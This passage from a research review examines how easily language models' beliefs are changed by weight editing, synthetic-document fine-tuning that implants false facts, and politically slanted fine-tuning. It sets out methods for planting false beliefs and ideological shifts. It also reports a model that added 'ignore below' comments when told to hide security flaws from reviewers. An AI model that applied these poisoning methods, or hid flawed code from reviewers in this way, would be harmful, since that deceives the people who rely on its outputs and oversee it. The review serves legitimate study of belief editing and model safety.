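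All the correlations are statistically significant except those for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J's category chains, but they vary greatly in size. A correlation of 0.64 means that starting probability accounts for about 41% of the variation in results, while one of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent. The relationship is weakest for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, the largest of the three models. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu suggest that GPT-J may store this knowledge differently. Another possibility is that these methods succeed so often on GPT-J that little variation is left to explain.

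Simple arithmetic explains why starting probability should matter at all. A model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If an edit raises one token's score and leaves the others alone, the token's log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rise by the same amount. A probability of one half has log-odds of zero. Two new answers with different starting probabilities would need these shifts to reach it:

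- From 0.01: ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −4.6, so the edit must add about 4.6.
- From one in a million: ln(0.000001 / 0.999999) ≈ −13.8, so the edit must add about 13.8.

Suppose a model gives "cube" a probability of 0.01 when completing a sentence about how gravity weakens with distance, perhaps because physics textbooks mention other inverse-cube laws, and gives "up" a probability of one in a million when completing a sentence about which way a dropped cup moves. To make these answers likely, an edit must raise the log probability about three times as much for the cup as for gravity, even if everyday beliefs have no special protection. The original answers could have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999999, which most people would regard as much the same.

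The editing procedure can make this distance look like resistance to change. The search for the new value often runs for a fixed number of steps, such as the 25 that *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) used for MEMIT, so an answer that starts further away may still be further away when the search stops. A fairer test would continue the search until the new answer reaches a probability of one half, then compare the number of steps for everyday and theoretical answers that started at the same probability.

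### Whether the old answer matters

How entrenched a belief is depends on the model's existing answer, not the new one an editor wants to install. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu found no significant correlation between the old answer's probability and the result of the edit. If that is right, a model's confidence in its current belief does little to predict how hard the belief is to edit. But they mention this only as an early check and give no figures. Their measure of success also depends only on the new answer's probability, so it doesn't show whether the old answer is still a likely alternative.

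In an experiment with *LMEnt*, the suite for tracing what models learn during pretraining, researchers placed a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, before a prompt asking for the capital. Models accepted the false answer less often when the subject and the original answer had frequently appeared together in the training text. How often the subject had appeared with the false answer mattered less.

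This experiment changed the model's context, not its weights, so it does not contradict the other result. It also measured how often words appeared together, which can differ greatly between two equally probable answers. A model might assign 99% probability both to an answer it has seen a thousand times and to one it has seen a million times. If the second is harder to change, entrenchment would differ from prior probability, as the strata hypothesis requires. But the cause would be exposure, which would entrench famous scientific laws as much as everyday beliefs.

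### Why making a cat a plant is not a test of theory

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu also compared the two levels of their category chains. In all three models, the new answers in the abstract edits had lower probabilities before editing. The abstract edits were significantly less effective in three of the twelve combinations of model and method: MEMIT on both GPT-2 models, and ROME on GPT-2 XL.

Fine-tuning and LoRA showed no sign of this difference. The researchers tested only whether the specific edits were more effective, and the p-values for these two methods ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. In a one-sided test like this, a value near 1 suggests that the abstract edits worked slightly better. The abstract edits also started from lower probabilities, so fine-tuning and LoRA must have changed those probabilities more on average.

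"Abstract" here means higher in a hierarchy of categories, not more theoretical. Small children know that a cat is an animal, but people usually learn from a book or a breeder that a British Shorthair is a cat. The abstract edits therefore contradict everyday beliefs at least as directly as the specific ones do, so their difficulty is not evidence that theories are harder to edit. A defender of the strata hypothesis could even cite the MEMIT results as support, but the researchers did not compare abstract and specific edits with the same starting probability, so the arithmetic of log-odds may be enough to explain the results.

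### Repairing mistakes about common sense

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) edited commonsense judgments to correct them. They used short statements such as "soil absorbs oil", which the model had to label true or false. GPT-2 XL did barely better than chance, and the researchers could not find a specific part of the model where it made the judgment. Before editing, they therefore fine-tuned it on similar statements, which raised its accuracy to about 75%. The judgments then depended most on the early feed-forward layers.

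Next, the researchers edited the statements that the model still got wrong. ROME and MEMIT normally make the change at the subject of a sentence, but the truth of a statement like "soil absorbs oil" depends on every word. When the researchers adapted MEMIT to edit at the verb, it corrected 88% of the errors in one set of statements but made 7% of the correct judgments wrong. On another set, editing at the object worked best. A version of fine-tuning that ran for a fixed time corrected even more errors in the first set but made over half of the correct judgments wrong.

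The verb edits also improved the model's judgments of some closely related statements, but had little effect on others. In a set of follow-up questions, the share of correct judgments rose from 21% to 57% for statements that used a synonym for the subject, and from 23% to 71% for those that used a synonym for the object. It rose only from 34% to 37% for paraphrases of the whole statement, and did not rise for statements that gave supporting reasons. However, these experiments provide little evidence about entrenchment, because the edits moved the model towards the truth and it had only recently learned to make such judgments.

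In *CONKE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a later system for repairing common sense in models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models to complete descriptions of everyday events and used a second model to flag implausible completions. They then used GPT-4o to restate the relevant knowledge in more general terms and apply it to new cases, and edited the models with ROME, MEMIT or GRACE, the last of which stores corrections outside the original weights. The edited models produced more plausible completions and did better on five tests of common sense. This is evidence that editing can improve everyday knowledge, but it might still be hard to edit a false belief into a model that is easy to correct.

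### Editing everyday categories and uses

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024), a benchmark of 976 category edits, comes closer to testing that resistance. The researchers changed the categories of familiar animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. For example, one edit might reclassify a Labrador as a cow. They used fine-tuning, ROME or a prompt to imagine the change, then gave the model multiple-choice questions.

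The model's categories were easy to change. It chose the intended new category in 98% of cases after fine-tuning, 78% after ROME and 100% with the prompt. ROME's lower score may be due to the method itself rather than to any resistance of everyday categories to change. While searching for a new value, ROME penalises changes to how the model continues "Labrador is a", which a category edit has to change.

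The new categories had much less effect on the model's answers about the subjects' properties. For example, a Labrador reclassified as a cow should no longer bark. Of the properties that should have changed, the model got 43% right after ROME, 47% with the prompt and 23% after fine-tuning, which is about what guessing would produce. People asked to imagine the same changes got 86% right. Because they were imagining the changes rather than believing them, their score is a fairer comparison for the prompt than for the weight edits.

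Hase and colleagues found that edits also spread poorly among facts that have nothing to do with common sense, such as the occupations in their artificial biographies. The Labrador's everyday properties therefore may not be more entrenched than its category. Familiarity also made little difference. The typical subjects in TAXI appear about ten times as often in a large collection of text as the atypical ones, such as Pekingese, but after ROME edits the model got 40% of the changed properties right for typical subjects and 45% for atypical ones.

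Powell and colleagues included only concrete, everyday categories and note that more abstract ones might behave differently. The same method could test theoretical categories. For example, an editor could reclassify the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, as a kind of quark and check whether the model now answers that the strong nuclear force acts on muons, as it does on quarks. If such edits spread further than edits about Labradors, after matching for starting probability, that would give the strata hypothesis some support.

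*CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) is a benchmark of 900 edits that give household objects unusual uses, properties or locations, such as using a butter knife to tighten screws. Reddy and Kuo edited a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and offered it five possible answers to each question. After 50 successive edits, the model chose the new answer 88% of the time with ROME, 90% with MEMIT and 93% with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit limits interference with other knowledge, but it failed to implant false beliefs deeply in tests by Slocum and colleagues.

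These high scores show that edits about everyday objects aren't always difficult. But the edits describe unusual circumstances in one home, such as tightening a screw with a butter knife or keeping a pillow in the freezer. Both are possible, so the model can accept them without changing any general belief about how objects behave. The scores therefore don't show that everyday beliefs are easy to overturn.

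### Free-text answers and dispersed storage

Editors do much worse on CKEBench, which asks for longer answers. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) introduced this benchmark, which has 15,600 items about objects, events and social life, with target answers that average 16 tokens. One item says that someone is about to get married and asks what they want as a result, and the target is "live happily ever after". MEMIT scored 46% for efficacy on GPT-J, and the researchers' own method scored 60%. They used GPT-4 to judge how similar the model's answer was to the target.

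They also ran a version of the noise-and-restoration experiment used to develop ROME, to find where models store such knowledge. Facts such as which company owns Beats Music depended mainly on particular feed-forward layers, while commonsense knowledge seemed to be spread over many feed-forward and attention layers. This appears to support Li and colleagues' speculation that core knowledge is widely distributed, which would make it harder to change with a small local edit.

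But the facts and the commonsense items also differed in form. "Apple" is a single word, while the commonsense answers were usually whole sentences. Producing a sentence requires grammar, context and several word choices, so more of the network may contribute whatever the sentence is about. Gupta and colleagues found a clearer concentration in the early layers when their models only had to answer true or false. Even if storage is dispersed, that may not be why edits fail. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* notes that the layers picked out by noise-and-restoration experiments are not always the best ones to edit.

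Other work shows that longer answers also make facts unrelated to common sense harder to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words instead of writing strictly from left to right. MEMIT often failed when the new name was several tokens long, and correcting for this substantially improved the results. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), most methods that change weights did poorly on facts about whole events, even after only one edit. *ManiEdit* (2026) treats long passages of factual text as a problem that needs its own editing method.

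Failed commonsense edits are also harder to interpret because many questions have several acceptable answers. Gupta and colleagues point out that the Eiffel Tower is in one city, but an apple can be red, green or yellow. Similarly, someone about to get married might want to live happily ever after, find a caterer or call the whole thing off. If a model mentions the caterer after an edit, it has failed to give the target answer, but it has not kept a belief that contradicts that answer. Zhang and colleagues add that common sense often has no stable correct answer because it varies with context and culture.

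Format and the number of acceptable answers therefore explain the low scores on CKEBench better than entrenchment does. Everyday beliefs don't always involve long answers or many acceptable ones. The question of which way a dropped cup moves has a one-word answer, "down", with no good alternative, while a chemist asked why iron rusts could give many acceptable answers of several sentences. Researchers could separate the effects of format and subject by writing questions with short and long answers about both everyday and theoretical subjects. If short everyday answers were as easy to edit as short theoretical ones, the dispersed storage found with CKEBench would probably be a result of its format.

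### Larger models and stricter tests

Most of the detailed results above come from models that were small by the standards of 2024. The correlations with starting probability, for instance, come from models released between 2019 and 2021. The GPT-J results in particular make it risky to assume the same pattern holds in larger models. Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on the strongest closed models because they do not have the weights.

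Recent work uses somewhat larger models. For example, *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* tested edits to facts about whole events in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied editing methods to moral judgments, mainly in GPT-2 XL, with a smaller experiment using ROME on Llama-2. It extends editing to the value judgments in ideological beliefs, but not to large models.

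Stricter tests have also cast doubt on older success rates. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that much of the apparent success of editing is illusory. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* reports that edits often fail when other text comes before the question. The old answer may therefore survive in some form, much as science students keep their earlier intuitions. This would support the strata hypothesis only if everyday beliefs returned more often than theoretical beliefs with the same starting probability.

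## Experiments that train models on documents asserting false facts

Weight edits rewrite one sentence at a time, and the model's other beliefs often don't change to match. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is closer to pretraining, because the model learns a claim from thousands of documents. Researchers can apply it to any claim they can describe in prose, including laws of physics and rules of arithmetic, which the ROME and MEMIT experiments left out. They have also tested the results of SDF more thoroughly than those of weight edits, measuring how much training a claim needs, whether the old answer returns under pressure, and how far the change spreads. These are the three signs of entrenchment that research on people suggests.

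### From an invented world to a trained model

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, wanted to know whether developers could make AI systems safer by changing what they believe, for example by replacing a model's knowledge of how to make a poison with false instructions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers start with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
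2. They reduce this description to a set of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists the types of document that might mention it, such as news stories or textbooks, and proposes specific documents of each type.
4. The language model writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
5. The researchers train the target model on the documents, usually about 40,000 of them, as if they were more pretraining text.

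The universe context partly solves a problem that Hase and colleagues raised, which is that nobody can list the right consequences of a large change in belief. For example, if gravity followed an inverse-cube law, it is unclear whether the length of a year on Earth would change. The context can settle such questions in advance so that the documents agree with one another. This agreement turned out to matter when Wang and colleagues tested the effect of revising the documents. Revision seemed to help greatly at first, but they then found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts. After they fixed the bug, revision helped much less.

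The experiments used twelve false claims and several models, mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four claims were about events after the model's training data ended, four were about earlier events, and four contradicted basic knowledge. After training, the models answered most questions as if the claims were true. In the hardest test, the model read the true and false descriptions together and chose which was more likely to be correct. It chose the false one most often for the later events, less often for the earlier events, and least often for the claims that contradicted basic knowledge, which were the least plausible.

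Wang and colleagues also trained the models further on worked mathematics problems to see whether the new beliefs would fade, and found that they did not. This does not contradict the finding of Ji and colleagues that fine-tuned models tend to return to their earlier behaviour. Those models lost their new behaviour when trained on text that opposed it, whereas the mathematics problems were unrelated to the new beliefs, such as those about how to bake a cake.

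### The 24 claims and the beliefs they contradict

Slocum and colleagues extended this work with more claims and harder tests. They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and implanted one claim at a time. For each claim they used 40,000 synthetic documents, which totaled about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to write. Models trained only on these documents tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations, so the researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document.

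The researchers divided 24 false claims into four classes by plausibility. False claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff contradict nothing in its training data. Those about events before the cutoff contradict something it may have read, but not its general picture of the world. Subtle claims are technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, and egregious claims conflict with basic scientific or historical knowledge. The table sorts the same claims by the kind of belief they contradict.

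| Class | Close to an everyday belief | Theoretical belief | Particular fact or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious (9) | Bees can fly at over 80 mph; lightning forms exact circles, triangles and hexagons; 2 + 2 has different answers in different places | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Cakes bake at 450°F; programmers commonly mark code with "ignore below"; the Berlin Wall was a hoax until late 1989; New Zealand has a third main island; the Great Wall of China continues under the Pacific |
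| Subtle (5) | None | Antarctic bedrock would rise 15 metres a year if the ice sheet collapsed; Roman concrete repairs itself with methane; large neural networks all converge on equivalent solutions; traders are unconsciously drawn to Fibonacci ratios; small children dream in black and white | None |
| Before cutoff (5) | None | None | Five events, such as Kansas voters removing abortion protections in 2022 |
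| After cutoff (5) | None | None | Five events, such as the defeat of an uprising in Syria in December 2024 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Anyone who has watched bees expects them to be slower than a car on a motorway, people can see in a storm that lightning is jagged, and number is one of the core systems that Spelke describes. But these three claims also rely partly on theory. The description of the bees attributes their speed to a "defensive hyperspeed phenomenon", the description of lightning appeals to electromagnetic fields, and children learn sums at school. The cake claim is about ordinary objects, but people learn oven temperatures from recipes. None of the 24 claims denies that cups fall, that solid things last or that people act on what they want.

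Slocum and colleagues chose the classes to vary plausibility, not to compare everyday beliefs with theoretical ones. All three claims closest to everyday beliefs are egregious, while five of the six theoretical claims are subtle. Averaging the results for each kind would therefore make everyday beliefs look harder to overturn even if only plausibility mattered. The inverse-cube law is the only egregious theoretical claim, and comparing that one claim with the three about bees, lightning and arithmetic would give weak evidence.

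The list does not cover ideological beliefs either. A model can come to believe that Kansas voters removed abortion protections without changing its view of abortion. Slocum and colleagues say their results may not extend to value judgments or whole systems of connected beliefs. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* studies SDF alongside training on liberal and conservative conversations, which is a more direct way to change political views.

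### How far an implanted claim spreads

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 instructions designed to make Llama accept the claim, and kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they broke each universe context into single-sentence facts and used AlphaEdit to insert them into the model.

They then asked questions that depended on the claim without stating it. To test the belief that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on the claim only indirectly, because hotter ovens may wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers dropped ambiguous answers, so a model that gave many of them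 could still get a high score.

Prompting and SDF both led the model to use the false claims in its reasoning, though less reliably for egregious claims when it had a practical task. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often installed one detail or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent belief, and adding more edits did not consistently help. One reason is that AlphaEdit requires each fact to be written as a subject and an object, and a story about a referendum or a theory of concrete does not divide neatly into such pairs. Its failure is therefore better evidence of the method's limits than of how firmly the model held its original beliefs.

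SDF worked better when the documents were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on more varied documents, but much worse on questions about indirect consequences.

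Paraphrases only repeat a claim, while a recipe, a safety manual and a repair bill each depend on it in a different way. The belief that cups fall is implied in ordinary text far more often than it is stated. To overturn it, the training documents would probably have to describe kitchens, accidents and shopping trips in a world where cups float. Nobody has reported training a model on such documents.

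### Whether the claim survives a challenge

A model could use a claim in its work and still drop it when someone objects, so Slocum and colleagues challenged the trained models in three ways. They told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a passage that supported the claim. They also had another language model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

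Under this pressure, models often abandoned claims implanted by prompting. They kept most of those implanted by SDF, except for some of the egregious ones. For example, the researchers warned the models about false training and asked about the Kansas vote. The prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the true result, but the SDF model repeated the false claim that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a passage about the vote, it raised a confused quibble about whether courts were still blocking the resulting abortion ban and did not flag the false result.

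Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not consistently weaken a model's belief in implanted false claims. They implanted six such claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In 10% of cases or fewer, the model switched between the false claim and the truth partway through its reasoning, usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. The researchers caution that developers may not have trained current models to question their own firm beliefs, so this result could change.

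Evidence was more effective than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true description, the SDF models became much less likely to give the false answer. But a false search result also had a large effect on the original model, which had never been trained on the false documents. For most classes, this effect was about as large as that of the true result on the SDF models. The SDF models' shift toward the true answer therefore does not show that they had kept the old belief, because these models readily accept claims in authoritative documents.

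Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each training document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Some versions also listed the specific errors. When asked, the model could recognise from the notice that the documents were false. Training on them still implanted the more plausible claims about as well as training on documents without the notice, which weakened belief only in the egregious claims. A model seems to need both existing knowledge that contradicts a false claim and a reason to distrust its source to resist believing it.

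A different instruction did prevent the change. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an order to pretend the false claim was true, and when they removed the order for testing, the model no longer endorsed the claim. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role, not how it answers in its normal character. This fits the simulator view of models, so an experiment on everyday beliefs must check how the model interprets its documents. Documents about a world where cups float read like fantasy, while documents about a world with a different law of gravity can read like a physics textbook. Everyday beliefs could then appear to resist training only because the model treated the documents as fiction.

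### Inverse-cube gravity and the hot oven

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the pull between them to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*³

the pull would fall to an eighth. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about this false law, and it went on to use the cube when solving a physics problem. When it read descriptions of both laws and had to choose, however, it recognised that gravity does not follow an inverse cube.

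Slocum and colleagues found the same split in Llama. The model used the false law in physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when they asked it to critique a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

Science students also keep an old answer alongside a new one, but they return to the old one when they are rushed. The model gave the new answer by default and returned to its old belief when the researchers invited it to look for mistakes.

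The request to say what is false in the passage explains part of this, because it implies that something is, and a model that has learned both laws can guess which one the question is about. But the same request did not restore the truth about Kansas. One difference is that physics offers many more ways to catch the error. Under an inverse-cube force, a planet nudged off a circular orbit would spiral into the Sun or out into space, so the false law conflicts with what a model has learned about planets, moons and satellites. Many textbooks also state the inverse-square law. The model may therefore have returned to that law because it is connected to many other beliefs or because it is repeated often, and a belief about falling cups could have both advantages too.

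The oven temperature is also in the egregious class, but it is connected to fewer other facts. A cake baked too hot would burn on the outside, but no large body of knowledge depends on the correct setting. Qwen3-32B, trained to believe that 450°F is correct, spent nearly 1,000 tokens reasoning about the right temperature. It mentioned that 350°F is common advice, weighed the two, and still chose 450°F.

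Taken alone, these two cases suggest that the theoretical belief was harder to change than the practical one, but they are weak evidence against the strata hypothesis. The cake claim contradicts recipes rather than an untaught belief, and the two results come from different models under different kinds of pressure. Gravity was not among the six claims in the reasoning experiment.

The split between using a claim and endorsing it also occurs outside physics. Wang and colleagues implanted in Claude 3.5 Haiku the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model almost always recognised this as false when it read both a true and a false description. Yet when they instructed it to hide security flaws in code, it sometimes added these comments. Whether the model appears to believe the claim therefore depends on whether an experimenter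 looks at its actions or its considered judgment.

### Documents needed and prior probability

The closest measure of entrenchment in these experiments is the number of documents needed to implant a claim. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. The false belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. By 10,000, models asked directly accepted most of the subtle false claims and most of those about events before their knowledge cutoff. Acceptance of egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

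Teaching models egregious claims also required more varied documents. When the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed but used fewer documents, repeating each one more often, models still learned the more plausible claims almost as well. For the claim about "ignore below" comments, however, the share of answers that fitted the falsehood fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000. This is the only individual claim for which they discuss exact percentages, and it concerns a habit of programmers, so it does not help to compare everyday with theoretical beliefs.

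The researchers tested whether two measures of a claim's plausibility, both taken before training, predicted how hard it would be to implant. The first was the original model's own rating of the claim on a scale from 1 to 10, which predicted success only weakly. The second came from multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. They averaged the log probability that the original model gave to the false option over the questions about each claim, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this average to the results after training. The second measure predicted success much better, with an *r*² near 0.6 for most tests, so the curve accounted for about 60% of the variation among the 24 claims.

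This is stronger support for the prior-probability explanation than Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu found with their measure of perplexingness in weight edits. It also covers a more relevant range of claims, from particular events to laws of nature. But the figure probably overstates how well prior probability predicts resistance to change, because the curve predicts how often the trained model agrees with a claim, not how much training increased its agreement. The original model already rated many of the false events after the cutoff as more plausible than the true ones, partly because the researchers had chosen surprising news. Those false claims would have high prior probability and high agreement even if training had no effect. A better test would subtract the original model's rate of agreement from the trained model's, or count the documents each claim needed to reach a fixed level of acceptance.

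Other influences, such as centrality, document quality, chance and the kind of belief involved, could account for the remaining 40%. If the strata hypothesis is right, models should accept claims that contradict everyday beliefs less often than their prior probability would suggest, which would put those claims below the curve. Claims that contradict theoretical beliefs should lie on or above it. Three near-everyday claims are too few to test this, but the same analysis would work with a few dozen of each kind.

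Belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with model size across open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues saw no clear trend across three Claude models of increasing capability. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Looking for belief in a model's internal activity

A model might learn to act as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. To check this, both groups of researchers used linear probes. As a model reads a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

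P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

The researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the probe separates statements known to be true from those known to be false. They can then apply it to statements about an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues trained their main probe on 200 statements that assign something to a category, such as a statement that a named company is a company or that it is a plant. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the original true statement as false.

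By this measure, SDF changed how the model represented most claims, but not the most egregious ones. Prompting did too, although the model often abandoned prompted claims when challenged. The probe may therefore detect what the model treats as true in the current conversation, whether or not the model would keep endorsing it.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained a new probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. If the probe could identify a false claim left out of its training, something in the model's activity still distinguished that claim from the truth.

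The probe missed all the false events after the cutoff and three of the five before it, but identified the other implanted falsehoods. Everything it missed was a plausible event. It identified the subtle claims, which are all theoretical, as well as the egregious ones, so its results give no sign that models represent everyday beliefs in a special way.

The probe might detect traces of the machine-written training documents' style rather than disbelief. The 20 implanted true claims are meant to control for this. The model learned them from documents made in the same way, so a probe that marked everything synthetic as false would misclassify them. When the researchers left these true claims out, the probe detected more of the false events before the cutoff. This shows that SDF leaves a trace of its own and that the control removes some of its influence.

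Researchers examined a probe for false claims using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into features that people can often interpret. Some features were clearly related to falsehood, such as those for conspiracy theories and for wrong statements about geography and history. Another responded to hypothetical questions, such as how much helium would lift an elephant. But others responded to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and asking a trained model whether it held any surprising beliefs often led it to mention the implanted claim. The probe may therefore have learned to associate false claims with expressions of surprise.

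Comparing false claims with true ones may not correct for expressions of surprise in the documents, because a writer has less reason to call a true fact unexpected. The problem would be worse in a comparison of everyday and theoretical beliefs. A language model would probably express more surprise when writing about floating cups than about an unfamiliar law of gravity, so the difference in style could make it easier for a probe to distinguish the claim about cups from genuine knowledge. Researchers could reduce this risk by having every document present its claim as already well known.

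### Push-back and the sense of what is real

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every claim. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact in a marked section before each document so that the model would learn to accept whatever appeared there. They mostly used Qwen3-8B. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, the original model accepted the facts as its own knowledge 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

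For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger also used ordinary SDF to train 25 models on one false fact each. In their push-back test, a user asks whether the model is sure, then tells it that authoritative references state the opposite. A belief counts as held only if the model asserts it at the start and after both objections. The ordinary SDF models held their beliefs better than the model that took its facts from the prompt. That model was still weak on egregious facts and on events after its knowledge cutoff. It has the least knowledge contradicting those events, so plausibility cannot fully explain the results. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model had no memory of its own to connect the events with and attributed them to the prompt, which the scoring counts as a failure of belief.

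They also looked for disbelief in a way that depends less on the style of the documents. They used a Jacobian lens, a method that shows which words the activity in a model's middle layers makes more likely in the output. As the model answered, they measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, many such words appeared when the prompt contained a false fact. In an SDF model, far fewer appeared for the fact it had been trained on, but they still appeared for other falsehoods. This suggests that SDF can change a model's internal response to a particular claim and not just what it writes.

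Their collection of facts could support the comparison that Slocum and colleagues' list cannot. It contains 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas, including physics, cooking and weather, each paired with a true counterpart. These facts are also classed by plausibility, and the egregious class mixes kinds of belief. For example, one fact states that light travels more slowly than sound, "which is why we see lightning after hearing thunder". This contradicts both a physical theory and what anyone notices in a storm. Researchers could select facts that contradict only one kind of belief, match them for prior probability and centrality, and compare how many of each kind survive push-back.

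Such an experiment would need one more control, because SDF can affect beliefs that the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a test from *Grafting* (2026) by Nutter and colleagues, in which a model judges whether things are real or fictional. The score is the average probability the model gives to "real" for 24 real things, minus the average for 24 fictional ones. A model that separates them perfectly scores 1, and one that cannot separate them scores 0. Ordinary SDF made models worse at telling real things from newly invented ones, such as the Ondari River, while the model that took its facts from the prompt kept most of this ability. General tests of knowledge, science and mathematics would have missed the damage, because scores on them hardly changed.

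A model may accept a false claim after training partly because it has become worse at telling real things from invented ones in general. If training on 40,000 documents about floating cups led a model to answer that cups float, researchers would also have to check whether it had become more likely to accept other falsehoods, such as that people can walk through walls. Otherwise they could mistake a general loss of judgment for a change in one belief. The risk is greatest for the most implausible claims, because these need the most training.

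## Experiments that train models on political and moral views

Slocum and colleagues tested claims of fact, so their results don't show how easily training changes value judgments. Other researchers have trained models on political opinions, and the models' answers shifted after very little training. This seems to support the idea that ideological beliefs are easier to change than everyday ones.

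### A hundred slanted answers

Several later studies build on an experiment in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Pew Research Center survey questions and had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions and requests that invite an opinion on crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race or science. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, without naming the political leaning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers with one slant on one topic, leaving out any question that touched on the other five topics.

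The researchers used GPT-4 to classify each model's new answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), then averaged the scores. Before training, the models leaned left, most strongly on gender, race and the economy. Right-leaning training moved some scores by nearly 2, the full width of the scale. The shift also spread to topics outside the training data. GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science after training only on right-leaning answers about race. GPT-3.5 moved further than Llama-2, and other tests suggested that larger models were easier to shift.

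Much less training also worked. Training Llama-2 on a hundred right-leaning answers about gender moved it clearly to the right on the economy and race. A thousand slanted answers had a large effect even when mixed with 52,000 ordinary ones.

These hundred answers are far fewer than the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues typically needed to implant a false fact, but the difference doesn't show that opinions are easier to change than facts. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their models on questions and answers in the same form, whereas SDF models are trained on articles and manuals and then have to answer questions. Chen and colleagues also counted any move along a scale, while Slocum and colleagues checked whether the model accepted a particular claim.

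In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked inside four small Llama and Qwen models for the cause of the spread across topics. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each model on the same six topics and compared the activity of individual neurons, the units that make up the feed-forward layers. About 4% of neurons differed strongly between the two versions on every topic, and less than 1% did so only on particular topics. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right on all six topics. Keeping those neurons fixed during training reduced the spread by 20% on average, so most of it must have another cause.

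These results complicate the idea that central beliefs are harder to change. Political opinions in these models are connected, but the connections spread the change from one topic to others instead of preventing it.

### Shades of left and right

Most of this work treats politics as a choice between two sides. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to teach models five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. They collected statements by American politicians and placed each politician on the scale based on whose bills that politician had co-sponsored. They then fine-tuned three models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, first towards the left, the centre or the right, and then towards one of the five positions. The training tasks included answering questions, ranking statements and filling gaps in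 party manifestos.

Fine-tuning separated the two ends of the scale, progressive left and conservative right, far more than instructions did. On one political test, the average gap between them was about 4 points when the original models were only told which position to take, and 28 points after fine-tuning. Adding the instruction to a fine-tuned model made little further difference.

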